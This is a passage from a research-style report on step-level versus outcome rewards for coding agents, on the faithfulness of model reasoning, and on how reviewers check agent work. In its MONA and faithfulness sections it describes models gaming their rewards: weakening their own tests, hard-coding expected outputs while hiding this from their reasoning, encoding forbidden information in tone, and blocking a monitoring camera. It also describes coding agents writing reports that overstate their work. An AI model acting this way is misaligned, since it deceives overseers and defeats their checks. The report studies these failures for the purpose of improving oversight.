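| To train the model and choose a solution | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

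Outcome feedback nearly matched process feedback on final answers, and it needed only a few tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. It produced worse reasoning, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the human raters, who checked 200 right answers per system, often disagreed. Without a reward model, the share of right answers with mistakes in their reasoning was 7.9% for outcome feedback and 4.8% for process feedback if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough. Some of the mistakes were also minor, such as the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" in a solution with correct arithmetic.

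The gap in the last two rows is small because a reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer was right also learned to judge the steps. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, this model's scores agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer itself. In maths, a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, and the researchers warned that the result might not hold in other fields.

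Lightman and colleagues used a stronger base model, GPT-4, and harder competition problems. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to each question to choose from, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

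These two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained the small models on the same solutions with different kinds of label. The models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, but when a solution is wrong, an outcome label shows only that it contains a mistake, while step labels also show where.

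This is good evidence that step labels produce a better model for grading maths solutions. It doesn't show that they improve the model that writes the solutions, because Lightman and colleagues never trained that model with these rewards. Uesato and colleagues did, starting from the same model trained on human solutions in both cases, and the final-answer error was 12.9% with a process reward model and 12.7% with an outcome reward model.

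### Why code is different

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Code only partly meets the condition for outcome feedback. A computer can test thousands of programs without human help, but the tests are often incomplete, as shown by gaps of more than 40 points between scores on visible and hidden tests in SpecBench.

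Tests of large programs can also be slow. *DeepSeek-R1* made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long. On LiveCodeBench's short problems, R1 scored 65.9%, compared with 36.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but not the same reasoning training. On the repository repairs of SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. Feedback during an attempt would be most useful on long tasks like these repairs, where each final result takes a long time to obtain.

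But it is hard to say what a good step is on such tasks. A line of algebra is right or wrong by itself, while the value of opening a file depends on what the agent does with it. In their survey, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write an agent's reward for action a in situation s as

- r_task when the task is complete,
- r_sub(s, a) for progress at a step,
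- 0 otherwise.

Most of the difficulty is in r_sub, because someone has to define progress before the task is finished.

### Step rewards for coding agents

Dihan (2026), in *SWE-Shepherd*, defined progress by hand. An action earned reward for running successfully, opening a relevant file, changing the right file, improving the test results or avoiding repetition, with credit for later progress too. A reward model learned to predict these scores from more than 15,000 examples, collected on SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set. It then chose among candidate actions for mini-SWE-Agent, a simple coding agent running GPT-5-mini. These are the results on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

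| | Tasks resolved | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-Agent alone | 57% | 15.2 | $0.029 |
| With the process reward model | 51% | 12.2 | $0.053 |

The agent took fewer steps but solved fewer tasks at nearly twice the cost. A difference of six tasks in 100 could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that step scores do harm. But the scores barely differed between success and failure, averaging 0.489 on tasks that the agent resolved and 0.482 on tasks that it didn't. An agent can open the right file, edit it and run the tests while misunderstanding the bug, and it would score almost the same as one that understood it. The result counts against these particular rules more than against step rewards in general. The experiment also didn't test training with step rewards, because the reward model only selected actions.

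Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained a coding model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and improved its reward model at the same time. Training raised the coding model's scores from 31.3% to 43.2% on LiveBench, from 26.9% to 34.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 21.2% to 27.3% on CodeContests. Training with a fixed reward model and fixed tasks raised the LiveBench score to 38.8%. Improving the reward model added 1.2 points, and adjusting task difficulty added another 3.2.

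These gains don't show that step rewards work better than test rewards, because the "steps" here are tests. The coding model writes a complete program, and the reward model writes unit tests that each check one aspect of it. A test is valid if every program known to be correct passes it. A valid test gains a point for each faulty program that fails it, and an invalid test loses a point for each faulty program that passes it. This is a promising way to get better tests, but the reward still comes from running the finished program. Wang and colleagues did compare step rewards with outcome rewards alone, but only on computer-use tasks and text games.

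Gan and colleagues come closest to answering the question, on the narrower task of writing a test that exposes a bug. Given a problem description and a faulty program, the model has to produce an input on which the program fails and the correct output for that input. For the order tool, a good answer would be a file with March orders of 100 and 50 and a refund of 30, with an expected total of 120. The model works in fixed stages, mainly analysing the bug, designing the input and predicting the output, so it is easy to compare the same stage across attempts.

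The outcome reward gives one point for an input that triggers the bug and one for the correct output. Gan and colleagues added the step scores only when an attempt earned both points, so the step scores distinguish only between successful attempts. They did this to stop the model from earning high step scores with useless tests. The table gives the share of tests that met both conditions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model size | Outcome reward only | With step rewards |
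|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 437 | 3B | 20.14% | 22.20% |
| CodeContests+ | 437 | 7B | 25.17% | 27.69% |
| TestCase-Eval | 3,341 | 3B | 8.74% | 9.82% |
| TestCase-Eval | 3,341 | 7B | 8.98% | 9.67% |
| MBPP+Fix (Hard) | 170 | 3B | 22.35% | 24.12% |
| MBPP+Fix (Hard) | 170 | 7B | 27.06% | 28.24% |

Step rewards helped in all six comparisons, but the gains were small, at most 11 more tasks out of 437. The comparisons come from only two model sizes, so they aren't six independent confirmations.

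Keeping the scores separate by step seems to matter. When Gan and colleagues combined an attempt's step scores into one number, the 7B model's result on CodeContests+ ranged from 23.80% to 26.77%, depending on the method. Two of the four methods did worse than using no step scores.

Another change helped more than step rewards did. When an attempt triggered the bug but predicted the wrong output, the software ran a correct program to get the right output, and the model learned from that. Without step rewards, this change raised the 7B model's score on CodeContests+ from 25.17% to 28.38%. Adding step rewards raised it to 28.83%, a gain of only two tasks. Real execution results can apparently provide much of the benefit of a learned judge.

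### The case against process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* describes an early attempt to use process reward models, which was later dropped. The paper reports that it was hard to define fine-grained steps in general reasoning and to judge whether each step was correct, since labels from models might not be good enough and people couldn't label at the necessary scale. It also says that a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it to fix the problem takes more resources.

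These objections are worth taking seriously because the same developers got large gains in competitive programming from rewarding correct answers and passed tests. They also used reward models trained on preferences for general conversation, but limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps after seeing that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Still, they presented their failure with process reward models as a lesson from early development and said it didn't prove the approach can't work.

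A theorem from 2025 questions the need for step labels on other grounds. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* shows how to recover step rewards from total rewards alone. The method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. In the order tool, if programs with one version of `check_order` score lower on average whatever the other functions look like, the method attributes the loss to `check_order`. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a new way of working is at most a constant times

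H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage. It is large if the new way of working often takes steps that are rare in the data.

Earlier analyses seemed to require data that covered whole sequences of steps, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Under this theorem, the data only has to cover individual steps in the situations where they occur. For a program with four functions and eight versions of each, the data could cover 32 versions instead of 4,096 programs, provided that the value of each version doesn't depend on which versions of the other functions are used. The paper concludes that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors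 in horizon".

Those factors can be large. With ten times as many steps, it takes 1,000 times as many attempts to keep the same bound. The saving may also disappear for a language model whose situation at each step includes all the text so far, because its last step is then as rare as the whole attempt. The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards. If no test includes a refund, more attempts won't provide any information about refunds, though a person who reads `check_order` might notice a problem with them.

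The paper also proves that people who estimate step rewards from rollouts can safely reward the change in expected success that a step brings about, whereas rewarding expected success itself can lead to poor results. If expected success were the reward, a bad step that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80% would earn more than a good one that raises it from 20% to 50%. Gan and colleagues' label also uses the change, comparing success rates before and after a step.

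### Step judgments from outcome labels

The cost of human labels is the easiest of DeepSeek's objections to answer. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), a judge model learned to label steps although it was rewarded only for predicting the final result. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised the thinking version of Qwen3-4B from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a maths solution. A 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on step labels from rollouts and a stronger model scored 78.3.

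The judge needed to write out its reasoning to improve much. A version of Qwen3-4B without built-in thinking gained 13.9 points when it reasoned before labelling, but only 0.7 when it gave labels directly. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting final answers while its step labels got worse, perhaps because it had found a shortcut.

Training improved the judge's step labels more than its ability to choose correct solutions, which the labels are meant to support. When choosing among eight solutions to each maths problem, the trained judge picked a correct one 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have scored 78.1%.

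The method has not been tested on code, but results on agent tasks suggest that it would be harder to apply to code. Accuracy at finding an agent's first mistake rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the same thinking model. In maths, a wrong answer usually comes from a wrong step. An agent may instead fail because it never gathered some information, for example by forgetting to ask about refunds, so no step in the record is clearly wrong.

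Some evidence also suggests that learned step rewards do not always lead to reward hacking. In Wang and colleagues' computer-use experiments, training on the improved reward model's step scores alone worked better than training on human-written outcome checks. But that reward model had learned partly from outcomes, and it is unclear whether the advantage would last through much longer training.

### Approving steps without rewarding their results

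These studies all test whether step rewards help a model succeed, whereas *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) examines how to keep a model from learning to cheat over several steps when nobody can recognise the cheating. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The reward for each action includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later, but nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward.

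One experiment tested the method on a small version of test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed.

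Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to write tests that maximise r₁ + r₂, the reward for the tests plus the expected reward for the program. MONA trains it to maximise only r₁ when it writes the tests, and only r₂ when it writes the program. Suppose the model could write either varied tests for the order tool or ten tests whose correct total is always 0. Both sets are correct, so r₁ might be 0.9 for each. If the resulting program passes 60% of the varied tests or 100% of the trivial ones, the totals are 1.5 and 1.9. Ordinary training therefore favours the trivial tests, which a program can pass by always printing 0. Under MONA, the reward for writing either set is 0.9, so training doesn't favour the trivial one.

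The results largely matched this arithmetic. Over ten training runs with each method, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more measured reward than the MONA models but wrote worse programs, according to separate high-quality tests. The tests that the ordinary models wrote for themselves had become correct but too simple.

Both methods used the same step rewards, so rewarding steps was not enough to prevent the cheating. The cheating depended on whether the reward for the program could influence how the model wrote the tests. Many systems described as process supervision add step scores to an outcome reward, so a model trained this way could still increase its reward by weakening its own tests.

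For MONA to work, the overseer's approval also has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance. In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a rollout, in which a frozen copy of a model made the decision from the summary, the cheating came back, and the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. MONA therefore can't use step labels estimated from rollouts, the cheaper alternative to human labels that Gan and colleagues and many others use.

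MONA also doesn't prevent some kinds of cheating. In the second step, the model can still write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. It can also make a step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues argue that cheating within one step is usually easier to detect, and recommend making each step as large as an overseer can judge accurately. For a coding agent, that might be a function or a small set of changes, depending on how much of the program the overseer can understand at once.

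The drawback is that the model can't learn a plan whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A model trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In programming, an unusual design might look wasteful at first but make everything after it simpler. An overseer who didn't see the benefit would discourage the design, even if the finished program passed every test.

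A toy problem in which an agent pushes blocks around a grid illustrates the trade-off. When the approval was accurate, an agent that considered only its next reward did the task properly. When the approval was noisier, the agent had to consider more future rewards to do the task at all, but if it considered too many, it learned to block the camera monitoring it. A developer with an unreliable overseer would have to find a setting that avoids both failures.

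The programming experiment demonstrates how MONA works more than it predicts how MONA would perform in practice. It had only two steps, and the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first try to get better at detecting cheating. MONA's drawbacks would be easier to justify for an agent that writes many of its own tests and makes decisions that no reviewer can follow.

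## Does decomposition make a coding agent's work easier to understand and check?

MONA relies on an overseer who can judge each step, and much of the case for decomposition depends on small steps being easier to judge. The evidence for this is mixed. When one model answered subquestions in separate contexts, its written reasoning better reflected how it reached its answers, but the answers were somewhat less accurate. There is much less evidence that smaller pieces help people find errors in code.

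"Interpretability" can mean several things here. One is that a person can follow the agent's steps, such as "read the file, check each order, add up the months". Another is faithfulness, the degree to which those steps reflect what produced the result. If the agent copied the expected total from a test and then described adding up the orders, its account would be easy to follow but unfaithful. The word can also refer to the finished code. A programmer who knows about refunds can see, without reading the agent's reasoning, that `check_order` rejects negative amounts. None of this shows the model's internal computation, because the reasoning and the code are both outputs of the model.

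### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared ordinary chain-of-thought with subquestions answered in one context and subquestions answered in separate contexts. They tested a single model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With separate contexts, the model finds the year The Shins formed in one call and the year Paramore formed in another, then compares 1996 with 2004 in a final call.

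Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning, so the researchers tested faithfulness indirectly:

1. They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer is already settled after the first step, the later steps probably had little to do with it.
2. They had the model add a mistake to one step in a different context, write the rest of the reasoning from there, and answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its reasoning.
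3. They put something in the prompt that pushed the model towards a wrong answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "A". In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. The reasoning samples they read essentially never mentioned these influences, so a drop in accuracy is a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

| | Worked examples, no reasoning | Chain-of-thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
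|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Score for needing the full reasoning (higher is more faithful) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is "A" | −7.1 points | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 points | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

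Writing the reasoning as subquestions accounts for most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes, but that format alone made the model more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. The resistance to suggestions came from answering the subquestions in separate contexts. A model that works through subquestions in a single conversation can therefore still be steered by a remark at the start of it.

Separate contexts should help because the call that looks up when The Shins formed doesn't include the user's suggestion. Suppose the shop owner writes, "I think the bug is in `revenue_by_month`." An agent that investigates in the same conversation may find reasons to blame that function. A separate call that gets only the function and a list of orders can check whether the total is right without being influenced by the owner's guess. The final call does include the original question, which may be why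 accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain-of-thought. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them after getting no useful answer. Lost context can also look like an improvement in faithfulness. In another test, users described their own views before asking a question, and the model agreed with them 85.3% of the time with separate contexts and 95.3% with chain-of-thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't count this as greater faithfulness, because the subquestions had probably left out the users' views.

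The tests have other limits. An answer may stay the same despite an added mistake because the model noticed the mistake and corrected it, which is good. Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. For example, a call whose prompt didn't mention refunds could faithfully explain why its `check_order` rejects them. The tests also used question-answering tasks, not coding tasks, so their parts had little coupling.

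### What reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models write much more before they answer, but they still omit things that influenced them. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The unfaithful reasoning was also longer than the faithful reasoning, so longer reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful.

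Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low faithfulness isn't inherent to reasoning models. The figures also depend on the grader. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A model's reasoning can mention influences that its answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it showed the user, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. A main agent that receives only a subagent's final report could similarly miss influences mentioned only in the subagent's reasoning.

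These tests use artificial hints that a model can follow without much thought. There is some evidence that reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, as much of programming presumably requires. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, provide a test on code. They first give a more exact definition. If P is the prompt, C the chain-of-thought and A the answer, faithful reasoning should be

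- sufficient: H(A | C) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once one has read the reasoning;
- complete: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what is in the reasoning;
- necessary: changing C changes A.

By this definition, reasoning is incomplete if it omits a hint that changes the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues test necessity by adding mistakes to the reasoning.

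Jia and colleagues trained a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, to repair faulty programs. The prompt included the visible tests, and the reward depended on passing them. The pass rate on visible tests approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%, because the model increasingly wrote lookup tables of the expected outputs. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its reasoning almost never included the table. The researchers then changed the training so that only the reasoning contributed directly to the update. The model still cheated, but the lookup table appeared in its reasoning much more often.

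The task made cheating easy and the model was small, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often. Readable code is more useful than readable reasoning here, because a programmer who opens the file can immediately recognise a lookup table. More generally, training that rewards or penalises the reasoning text itself can make that text less informative, since the model may learn to write whatever scores well.

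### Looking for mistakes in a coding agent's reasoning

Reasoning that omits some influences can still help explain a failure. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 runs of four reasoning models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks that often need long changes. Another model extracted every claim in the reasoning that could be checked against the task or the original code, and an agent checked them. The average run had 191 such claims, and at least 9.6% of them were false. The models understood what the task required better than how the existing code worked, with false-claim rates of 5.5% and 13.5% respectively.

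In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a `validate` method to the cache settings and wrote that the program would call it when loading its configuration. The program validates only the top-level sections, so it never called the new method and accepted settings that it should have rejected. The method could look fine on its own. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to check whether the program calls it.

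Wang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 incorrect repairs to at least one false claim. They then returned each failed run to just before the agent submitted its work, corrected one claim and asked the agent to revise. The agent fixed the related fault in 162 of 182 cases, although only 21 of these revisions solved the whole task. This suggests that the written reasoning is often connected to the code. It is weaker evidence that the false claim caused the fault, because the agent also learned from the correction where to look.

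A reviewer would have a harder job than the researchers, who had worked out how to repair each program before they searched the reasoning. False claims also appeared in 96.7% of successful runs, which often succeeded anyway because the agent later corrected itself or the repair didn't depend on the claim. In failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 led to a fault that the researchers identified. A reviewer who flagged every false claim would spend most of their time on harmless ones.

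It can be hard to tell which steps mattered even when all of them are easy to read. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used rollouts to measure how much each step of a maths solution changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance didn't change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, although the two remarks look equally important. Models that judged only the text identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model to judge the steps helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer and much less with correct ones. The experiments used small models and maths problems, so they are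 only a rough guide to coding agents, but they suggest caution about judging a step by how sensible it sounds, which also matters for process reward models.

### What gets lost in a report

Most people read an agent's final report rather than its whole log, and when an agent delegates work, other agents read reports too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and reports from 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them in Claude Code. Reports referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

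A good summary leaves out some details, such as every file the agent opened. It is more worrying that reports resembled the original plan more closely as the agent departed from it. Suppose the plan was to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but the agent read the file and edited it twice. A report that it read, edited and tested would match the plan completely and the log only in part. The measure is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims automatically, but the model's labels matched human labels on only 55 of 99 claims, so they drew no conclusion from the count.

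In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected when users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved.

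One of Yang and colleagues' cases shows how a claim can change as it passes between agents. An app was playing no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving the signal. The final report presented this as the established cause, although nobody had isolated the component. Each additional report that delegation creates is another chance for this kind of error, but the study doesn't compare sessions with and without subagents, so it doesn't show how much delegation adds to the problem.

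The logs often contain enough information to catch such claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them with a plain request, and 87%, with a smaller share of false alarms, when it followed a procedure that checked each claim for the kinds of error seen in earlier cases. Checking each claim separately seems to have helped, though the procedure also included knowledge of common errors.

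### Do smaller pieces help people find errors?

No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors reviewers find in the same agent-written code change when it is shown whole and when it is split into parts. The closest evidence comes from studies of human-written code and of agents doing other kinds of work.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, had 28 developers and students review changes to a small Java game. The changes covered about 100 lines in seven files. They reorganised some existing code and gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour, and the researchers had planted three faults in them. Half the reviewers received everything as one pull request, a proposed set of changes. The other half received two pull requests, one for each purpose.

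| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Splitting the change didn't help reviewers find more faults or understand its purpose better. It did reduce false alarms, but this result is based on seven comments in total, and di Biase and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several outcomes. With 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The original change was small enough to read in one sitting, whereas an agent may produce thousands of lines.

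*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which project maintainers merged agents' larger pull requests less often than smaller ones. This is indirect evidence about whether smaller changes are easier to check. Larger changes may also attempt harder tasks, and a merged change can still contain errors, so the result doesn't show that reviewers find more mistakes in small changes.

Dividing an agent's log into steps doesn't necessarily make it easier to check either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once and found the step-by-step log long and repetitive. In one task, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price in six of the runs, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants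 noticed. In another task, a participant accepted the agent's claim in the log that a shopping cart held three items when it held only two.

The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a text summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to decide whether the agent's result was correct.

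| Display | Correct judgments when the result was wrong | Correct judgments overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with citations | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Participants did worst with the display that focused most on the process. When they accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. The study was small and used different tasks for each display, so the percentages are rough. But reasonable-looking steps could plausibly mislead people checking code too. "Read the orders, check them, add them up" sounds sensible even if the program doesn't handle refunds, whereas the owner would notice a listed assumption that all amounts are positive.

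In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with easier access to the agent's steps. Participants found errors faster than with the original log, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Showing people an agent's steps is more useful when the error is visible in those steps. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged an agent's finished work from either a chat record or a diagram of its workflow. The diagram helped more clearly on the two tasks where the error was visible in the workflow's structure. A diagram makes it easy to see that a step is missing, but not that a condition inside a step is wrong.

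### Many agents and the gaps between them

Parallel agents produce more text to read. In Wang and colleagues' study, an average single-agent run had 70 steps and nearly 25,000 tokens of reasoning, so ten such runs would have 700 steps and nearly 250,000 tokens. A subagent's run may be much shorter, but someone still has to find which log contains the decision that mattered.

Better displays may make a coding agent's work easier to check. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws an agent's run as a branching diagram and marks errors in red. In one example, a user saw three errors in one of two branches, opened each one and judged whether it affected the result. One was a shell command with too many arguments, the kind of failure that already produces an error message. The example doesn't show that the diagram would reveal a mistake that produces no message, and one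 user's experience can't show how much the display helps in general.

Mistakes between parts are harder to show because they may not appear in any single log or change. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported that it was done. Each step had succeeded, but the agent had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was meant to update hadn't changed. The user discovered this by looking at the pull request.

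The structure of the finished code doesn't remove this problem. Dividing a program into more files, as the multi-agent run on delta did, probably makes it easier to find a particular function, but nobody tested whether people understood that version better. In the time-zone example, a reviewer who sees `read_orders` and `revenue_by_month` as separate changes could reasonably approve both. If each agent had to list its assumptions, one would write that times are in UTC and the other that they are local, but someone would still have to compare the lists or test the whole tool to find the conflict.
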